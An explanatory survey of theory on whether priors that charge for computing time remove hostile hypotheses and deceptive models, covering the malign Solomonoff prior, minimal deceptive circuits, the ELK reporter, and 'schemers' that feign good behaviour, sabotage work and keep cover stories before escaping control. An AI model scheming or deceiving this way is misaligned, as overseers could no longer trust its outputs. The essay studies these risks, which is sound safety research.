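*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists several languages that might support such a prior. One language describes an environment as independent parts and as processes on different time scales, and allows the best policy to be computed in time polynomial in the length of the description. Kosoy also considers it plausible that deep learning already uses a prior of the right kind. She gives that possibility lower priority, partly because many others study it and partly because a breakthrough could make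 AI more capable before it is safe.

The most recent results come from three papers on predicting sequences. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) measures a string's complexity partly by the length of its shortest straight-line program, a list of rules that each join strings already built. For example, 21 rules are enough to write "01" about a million times. The first joins 0 and 1, and each of the other 20 doubles the result. Kosoy's predictor is efficient and makes few mistakes on strings with short programs of this kind.

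*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) studies sequences in which a small automaton can compute any symbol from the digits of its position, read from right to left. It also introduces "zipline" programs, which interleave strings instead of joining them, so that 000 and 111 make 010101. A related measure counts the equations needed to determine a string, where each equation fixes one symbol or makes two regularly spaced sets of positions equal. The number of mistakes a polynomial-time predictor makes is at most proportional to this count times the logarithm of the string's length. For a million symbols and 50 equations, the bound is about 1,000 times an unspecified constant.

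That predictor has no useful limit on its memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) fixes how many strings each layer of a zipline program interleaves. For suitably structured sequences, the new predictor's running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the data, and its memory grows far more slowly. But it recognises fewer patterns, and whether every such gain in efficiency requires a loss of this kind is an open problem.

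Kosoy describes these measures as candidate tractable analogues of Kolmogorov complexity. They are much narrower than $K$. For example, the digits of π have a short program but no known repetition for these predictors to exploit. So far the results cover only deterministic sequences without actions, but inferring a person's goals requires a prior over environments that respond to the person's actions. Kosoy sees no obstacle in principle to extending the results to random data and then to agents that act.

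## Whether charging for computing time removes hostile hypotheses

A universal prior gives some weight to every program that could have produced the data, and some of those programs may contain agents who want to influence whoever uses the prior. Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu explained it in more detail and collected the objections in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Kosoy tried to filter out such hypotheses with the precursor check. A simpler remedy would be to give less weight to programs that take longer to run, because a simulated universe has to run for an enormous number of steps before any agents appear in it.

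### How agents could get into a prior

Suppose an AI uses Solomonoff's $M$ to predict what a person will type next. Xu lists four programs that could do it. One simulates the person and the room, one the whole Earth, and one our universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and outputs what the person types in their simulation. $M$ ignores running time, and a larger simulation can have a shorter program because the early universe may take far less to describe than the Earth in its present state.

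Xu compares the fourth program to a trick in an invented programming language. Outside quotation marks, the language ignores any character of code unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. The shortest way to write nearly any program is therefore to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and call the command that runs quoted text. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, these short programs would bypass them.

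The inhabitants of the other universe might work out its laws, notice that a short program describes it, and realise that someone else's predictor may include that program. If they cared about that person's decisions, they could report accurate predictions for a long time, so that the predictor gave their program more weight, and then report a false one at an important moment.

Xu roughly estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells are either on or off. The rules take about 6 bytes in the most favourable language, a starting pattern 8 cells square takes 8 bytes, and a rule for reading off the output takes perhaps 2, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Nobody has shown that a pattern this small can lead to intelligent life, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He estimates that the observations leading up to an important decision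 would take at least a million bytes, far above that range, so a hostile program could be shorter than its rivals.

The inhabitants also have an advantage that Xu calls the anthropic update. They can concentrate on the one predictor in a million, or one in a billion, whose reference machine makes their universe simple. If they also ignore all but the most important decision in every thousand, they can give the remaining cases between a billion and a trillion times as much probability, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. They work this out by reasoning, so it adds nothing to the length of their program.

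### What the argument requires

A hostile hypothesis requires a short program that produces intelligent life. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth calls the hostile universe Adversaria and the universe with the predictor Predictoria. Life has to evolve in Adversaria, because a program that described intelligence outright could use that description to point to the predictor in Predictoria in fewer bits. If evolution takes very long, the program may also need many bits to specify when to start reading the output. Xu answers that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so the inhabitants could wait for a moment with a short description.

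The civilizations also have to want this influence enough to simulate other civilizations with computing power they could use for something else. Those with opposite aims might cancel out each other's influence. Xu suggests that 100 equally influential civilizations could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, which would give each a hundredth of the influence on average, but this only helps if they all follow the plan. Wyeth suspects that caring about every mathematically possible universe is a philosophical mistake. If so, few advanced civilizations might make that mistake.

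Controlling the output is a harder problem for the simulated inhabitants. If a Turing machine writes its output on a tape that it never reads, nothing inside the simulated universe shows what it has written. A machine with ten internal states that reads three tapes of binary symbols can be in 80 situations. In each it may write a 0, a 1 or nothing, so there are $3^{80}$ possible output rules, and guessing the right one takes about 127 bits. But non-hostile programs have this problem too, since very few output rules reproduce the signal from a particular camera. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the hostile channel only has to be simple compared with the channels of other programs that predict equally well. The inhabitants can also send their message through many channels at once.

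In *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the inhabitants could predict the user's behaviour. $M$ is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can use it or simulate someone who does. They can only study civilizations that use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, so it would give a slow universe like theirs almost no weight. If the substitute did include their universe, they would be simulating a predictor that simulates them. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, so their simulation could never catch up with their own present.

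A commenter replies that influence doesn't require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without simulating the government. This is a fair answer to the point about simulation, but nostalgebraist still thinks the gap between $M$ and any computable substitute could change the outcome completely. In some physical systems an arbitrarily small term has a large effect, as with the thin layer of air that clings to an aeroplane wing, and nobody has shown that this case is different.

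Finally, the hostile program must be competitive in length with the honest ones. It needs no extra code to predict well and then deliberately fail, because its inhabitants decide to do that themselves. Wyeth used to reject the whole argument and now takes it more seriously because of how $M$ treats location. An honest physical hypothesis has to specify where in the universe the data come from, and $M$ doesn't inherently favor a computer over the inside of a star as the source. Adversaria's inhabitants would only simulate decision makers, so their hypothesis can omit most of that specification. It isn't clear whether this saves as many bits as it takes to describe Adversaria, and Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

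$M$'s accuracy guarantee gives only limited protection. If an honest program of 1,000 bits predicts the data perfectly, $M$'s total surprise at the data is at most 1,000 bits. That still allows 100 predictions with 10 bits of surprise each, meaning that $M$ gives the truth a probability of 1/1,024. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader cites error bounds like this as a reason to trust such a predictor. Another replies that a hypothesis with its own goals can save its few errors for the predictions that matter.

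This argument is not a proof. Each premise is plausible to some people who have thought hard about it, but the lengths in bits are guesses.

### What a speed prior changes

The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the hostile program's length of 128 bits, which comes from Xu. The hostile program runs for $2^{400}$ steps, or about $10^{120}$. The other three programs are not hostile. Two are fast shortcut models, and the third is a physics model that simulates our universe from the beginning and then finds the typist. All four predict the data so far equally well. The last three columns give each program's complexity in bits, and a program that is one bit less complex has twice the weight.

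| Program | Length | Steps | $M$ | $S_{Kt}$ | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile universe | 128 | $2^{400}$ | 128 | 528 | 656 |
| Short shortcut | 300 | $2^{40}$ | 300 | 340 | 640 |
| Long shortcut | 1,000 | $2^{40}$ | 1,000 | 1,040 | 2,040 |
| Honest physics | 500 | $2^{390}$ | 500 | 890 | 1,390 |

Under $M$, the hostile universe has by far the most weight. $S_{Kt}$ penalizes it by 400 bits, which puts the short shortcut 188 bits ahead, but the hostile universe still outweighs the long shortcut by 512 bits. In general, it outweighs any instant honest model that is more than 400 bits longer. For honest models that take $2^{40}$ steps, this threshold falls to 360 bits.

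$S_{\text{Fast}}$ gives less protection because it counts length twice. The margin is only 180 bits, and the short shortcut's lead shrinks from 188 bits to 16.

A few hundred bits is a narrow margin when even a small neural network stores millions. A short learning algorithm could set the network's parameters from the data, but its errors while learning would also reduce its weight. The time charge, however, hardly grows once the hostile universe is running. If the short shortcut is slightly less accurate and needs 0.01 more bits per symbol to encode the data, it loses its 188-bit lead under $S_{Kt}$ after 18,800 symbols.

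Charging for computing time also does very little to separate hostile physics from honest physics. In the table, the hostile universe takes 1,024 times as many steps as ours, as it might if its inhabitants spent a thousandth of its computation on simulating us. The logarithm turns this factor into ten bits, which reduces the hostile universe's lead over honest physics from 372 bits under $M$ to 362 under $S_{Kt}$. Under $S_{\text{Fast}}$ the lead grows to 734 bits.

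Xu thinks a speed prior might reduce the influence of simulated agents, but notes that a universe with very fast agents could still have the most influence. Kosoy, in a review of his post, says the problem isn't specific to Solomonoff's prior. She thinks it requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's own observations, and enough intelligence to reason about which civilizations would run simulations. Such an AI doesn't have to simulate anyone. It can estimate what typical simulators would want, much as an economist predicts a market without modelling every trader, so a penalty on computing time wouldn't count the $2^{400}$ steps. David Matolcsi likewise argues, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), that Solomonoff induction contributes little to the problem.

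Xu suggests changing the prior by making the reference machine depend on very precise historical data, so that outside civilizations can't tell which version of the prior someone will use. This would remove the part of the anthropic update, about 20 to 30 bits, that comes from picking favourable machines, if the history is hard to simulate and the civilizations can't coordinate.

A reader of Wyeth's post prefers a hard limit, giving equal weight to every program up to a fixed length that finishes within a fixed time. This prior is computable and keeps an error bound like $M$'s. Another reader objects that a program simulating our universe would usually be too slow to qualify. Kosoy has the same worry about time-bounded priors. The predictor would have to find an efficient program that works, and that program might itself be a learner with goals. The first reader answers that science outside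 particle physics already consists mostly of approximations that take little computation.

### When the true explanation is slow

The fundamental laws of physics seem to be short to write down but slow to compute. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Evan Hubinger points out that the central equation of the Standard Model of particle physics fits on a page, while quantum systems are hard to simulate. Many known approximations give nearly the same results much faster, but there is no sign that nature uses them. A speed prior could therefore favour a shallow explanation that fits the data so far over the true one.

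Hubinger's example is a box of bouncing spheres that have so far collided only with their neighbours. The general rule checks every pair of spheres for a collision. A shortcut that checks only neighbours is faster and fits the data equally well, but it fails once the spheres start to mix. Lookup tables also fail on any case they don't contain.

The strength of this effect depends on how the prior penalises time. With 1,000 spheres, the general rule checks 499,500 pairs. If each sphere has ten neighbours, the shortcut checks 5,000 pairs and is about 100 times faster. $S_{Kt}$ counts only the logarithm of running time, so this speedup saves 6.6 bits. The shortcut is therefore favoured only if its code is less than 6.6 bits longer than the general rule's, and a list of neighbours probably adds more than that. A prior that penalised every step in full would easily favour the shortcut. It would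 also penalise hostile universes much more, but a penalty heavy enough to exclude them for certain also excludes most of physics.

Hubinger sees biology as a partial defence of speed priors. Evolution favoured brains that use little energy, and computations with fewer steps generally use less energy, so a prior that penalises computing time might predict people and animals well even if it predicts particles badly.

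### Can the smallest circuit be an enemy?

Christiano suspected that hostile agents arise when too much computing power is available. In *Open question* (2018), he asked whether selecting purely for efficiency would eliminate them. To make the question precise, he used Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. He asked whether the smallest circuit that predicts someone's behaviour to a given accuracy could be a "daemon", an agent that predicts well only because doing so currently serves its own goals.

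His intuition was that it couldn't. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well. A smaller circuit could omit that reasoning and have the answer "yes" built in, so it couldn't later switch to predicting badly. This is hard to prove. The natural method is to give a procedure that turns any daemon into the smaller circuit, but if the daemon is cryptographically scrambled, no efficient procedure can find the part to remove. The smaller circuit might still exist, so this rules out only that method of proof.

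Hubinger gave a conditional answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). The argument starts with a set of tasks, such as classifying images after seeing a few labelled examples, and makes two assumptions:

- The smallest circuit that does well on average across the set works by searching for a good policy for each task and then running it.
- On at least one task, the policy it finds is deceptive.

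Hubinger then merges the tasks into a single large one, whose starting state determines which of the original tasks the circuit faces. A circuit does well on the large task exactly when it does well on average across the original tasks, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. There is therefore a single task for which the smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The merging step is a valid proof, but it is the easy part of the argument. One commenter notes that it doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means, so it would work for any other property, and that it doesn't use the assumption about search either. The two assumptions are the more interesting claims, and the arguments for them are heuristic.

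Another commenter asks why the smallest circuit would search when it could have good policies built in. Hubinger replies that built-in answers take more space as tasks are added, while a learning algorithm stays about the same size. If each answer took 1,000 gates and a learner took 10 million, the learner would be smaller for any set of more than 10,000 tasks. The commenter accepts that a plain table of answers wouldn't be the smallest circuit in such cases, but expects the smallest to be a collection of good rules of thumb instead of a learner.

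If Hubinger's assumptions hold, a penalty on the outer circuit's computing time doesn't extend to the computing time of the policy it finds. The quickest search takes a policy that is easy to find, which is likely to be simple rather than fast. A speed prior could then bring back the preference for simplicity that it was supposed to replace.

### Charging a reporter for its time

In its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the Alignment Research Center considered a time penalty for a more specific problem. Suppose a powerful AI predicts the world, and its developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the AI knows. They want a "direct translator", which finds the answer in the AI's model of the world, but they may get a "human imitator", which works out what a person would say. If someone has put a photograph in front of a security camera, the translator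 reports the photograph, while the imitator says that everything looks fine. The two agree on every question to which people already know the right answer.

According to Hubinger, the hope in the report was that the imitator would be slower than the translator, because answering even one question requires it to run through a person's whole way of thinking about the scene, while the translator can look up what the AI has already computed. The report also gives counterexamples. The AI's model may be so much larger than a person's that finding anything in it takes longer than imitating the person. And if the training questions are easy enough for an imitator to answer them all correctly, the translator gains no accuracy from extra computation.

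Hubinger thinks the proposal fails mainly because of the trade-off between speed and length. Suppose the translator's code is 5,000 bits longer than the imitator's and runs 1,000 times faster. Under $S_{Kt}$, the extra speed offsets only about ten of those bits. A much larger time penalty would help the translator against the imitator, but if the penalty is high enough, the prior favours a lookup table of the training answers over both. To exclude the table, the prior has to penalise length again, and nobody knows how much longer the translator is. The report left open whether well-chosen training questions could give the translator a large enough advantage. These are counterexamples to a general guarantee, so the penalty might still work in a particular case.

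### Hidden goals in trained models

Many researchers worry that a trained model could behave well during training only because it has worked out that this will let it pursue another goal later. A preference for simplicity might favour such a model, because it can score well with almost any goal, including a very simple one, whereas the goal its developers intended may take a lot of information to specify. Charging for computing time might count against it, because it has to work out that it should behave well before it does so.

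Hubinger gives three replies to the argument from time. A model with a memory can store the conclusion instead of working it out again for every input. The model may also contain an inner search that prefers simple policies. Finally, any usable penalty must also take length into account, which restores the advantage of simple goals.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) is more hopeful. It assumes that training always includes some preference for simplicity, and argues that combining this with a preference for speed still generally disfavours deception. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), written under Hubinger's guidance, proposes penalizing the computation a model uses during training. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* surveys this literature and warns that much of it lacks formal proof, and that it is unclear how notions of speed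 for abstract computers apply to neural networks.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls these hidden-goal models "schemers", distinguishes the extra computing time they need from the extra complexity of the alternatives. Besides deciding to behave well, a schemer that sabotages its work before it escapes human control has to check that nobody will catch it, think of excuses and keep its cover stories consistent. A schemer that simply waits has less to do. Carlsmith also complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what "simple" means and how training is supposed to select for it.

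Whether the prior favours a schemer's goal over the intended one depends on how heavily it penalises each step of computation. Suppose the schemer's goal is 20 bits shorter, but scheming takes 1 per cent more computation. Under $S_{Kt}$, that extra computation adds only about 0.014 bits, so the prior strongly favours the schemer. But if each answer takes 10 billion steps and the prior adds one bit per million steps, the extra 1 per cent adds 100 bits, and the prior favours the intended goal. No theory establishes which penalty, if either, describes how neural networks are trained.

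### Networks that always take the same time

The theorems about $M$ and the speed priors concern all programs on a universal machine, with no fixed limit on how long a program may run. A standard neural network of a given size does the same number of operations for each input, so reasoning about deception doesn't make it slower. That reasoning does use layers and weights that the network could have used for the task. The lost capacity may matter a lot in a small network and hardly at all in one with capacity to spare.

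Training starts from random weights and makes small changes that reduce the error, rather than comparing all possible networks, so it can reach some networks easily and others hardly at all. One commenter on Hubinger's analysis therefore argues that the most important prior is how likely a function is under the random starting weights, which is neither program length nor speed. The additive constants that the invariance theorem leaves open also still matter here, because a network's size is fixed and no quantity grows large enough to make them negligible.

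A fixed limit on computation excludes the literal version of Christiano's scenario, because a network that does $2^{50}$ operations per step can't simulate a universe for $2^{400}$ steps. The network could still contain a learned goal, or reason about simulators as in Kosoy's version. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are closer to the theory, because they can take more or fewer steps and developers can penalize each one. But this penalty depends only on how much the model writes, not on what it computes within a step.

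Different measures of speed also give different results for networks. Circuit size counts all the gates, while circuit depth counts only the longest chain of gates that must run in sequence. A lookup table is huge but very shallow, since its entries can sit side by side, so a penalty on depth may encourage the memorisation that a penalty on size discourages. Hubinger leans towards size, partly because the number of gates is also a kind of description length, so the user doesn't have to set a separate weight for simplicity.

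Hubinger cites double descent as evidence from training. As researchers make a network larger, its performance on new data first improves, then worsens until the network reaches about the smallest size that can fit all its training data, and then improves again. If a smaller network counts as a faster one, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing about the size that performs worst on new data. A commenter objects that these experiments mostly vary the width of the layers, which hardly affects how long a network takes to run because the units in a layer are computed in parallel. Hubinger agrees that the argument doesn't apply to depth, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well.

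Double descent is evidence about accuracy on new data, not direct evidence about whether a network has a hidden goal. Hubinger expects more speed bias to make models safer on the whole, though they may perform worse, but he bases this on judgement rather than measurement. A direct test would be to train the same kind of model with and without a penalty for computation and count how often a hidden goal appeared. Nobody appears to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026.
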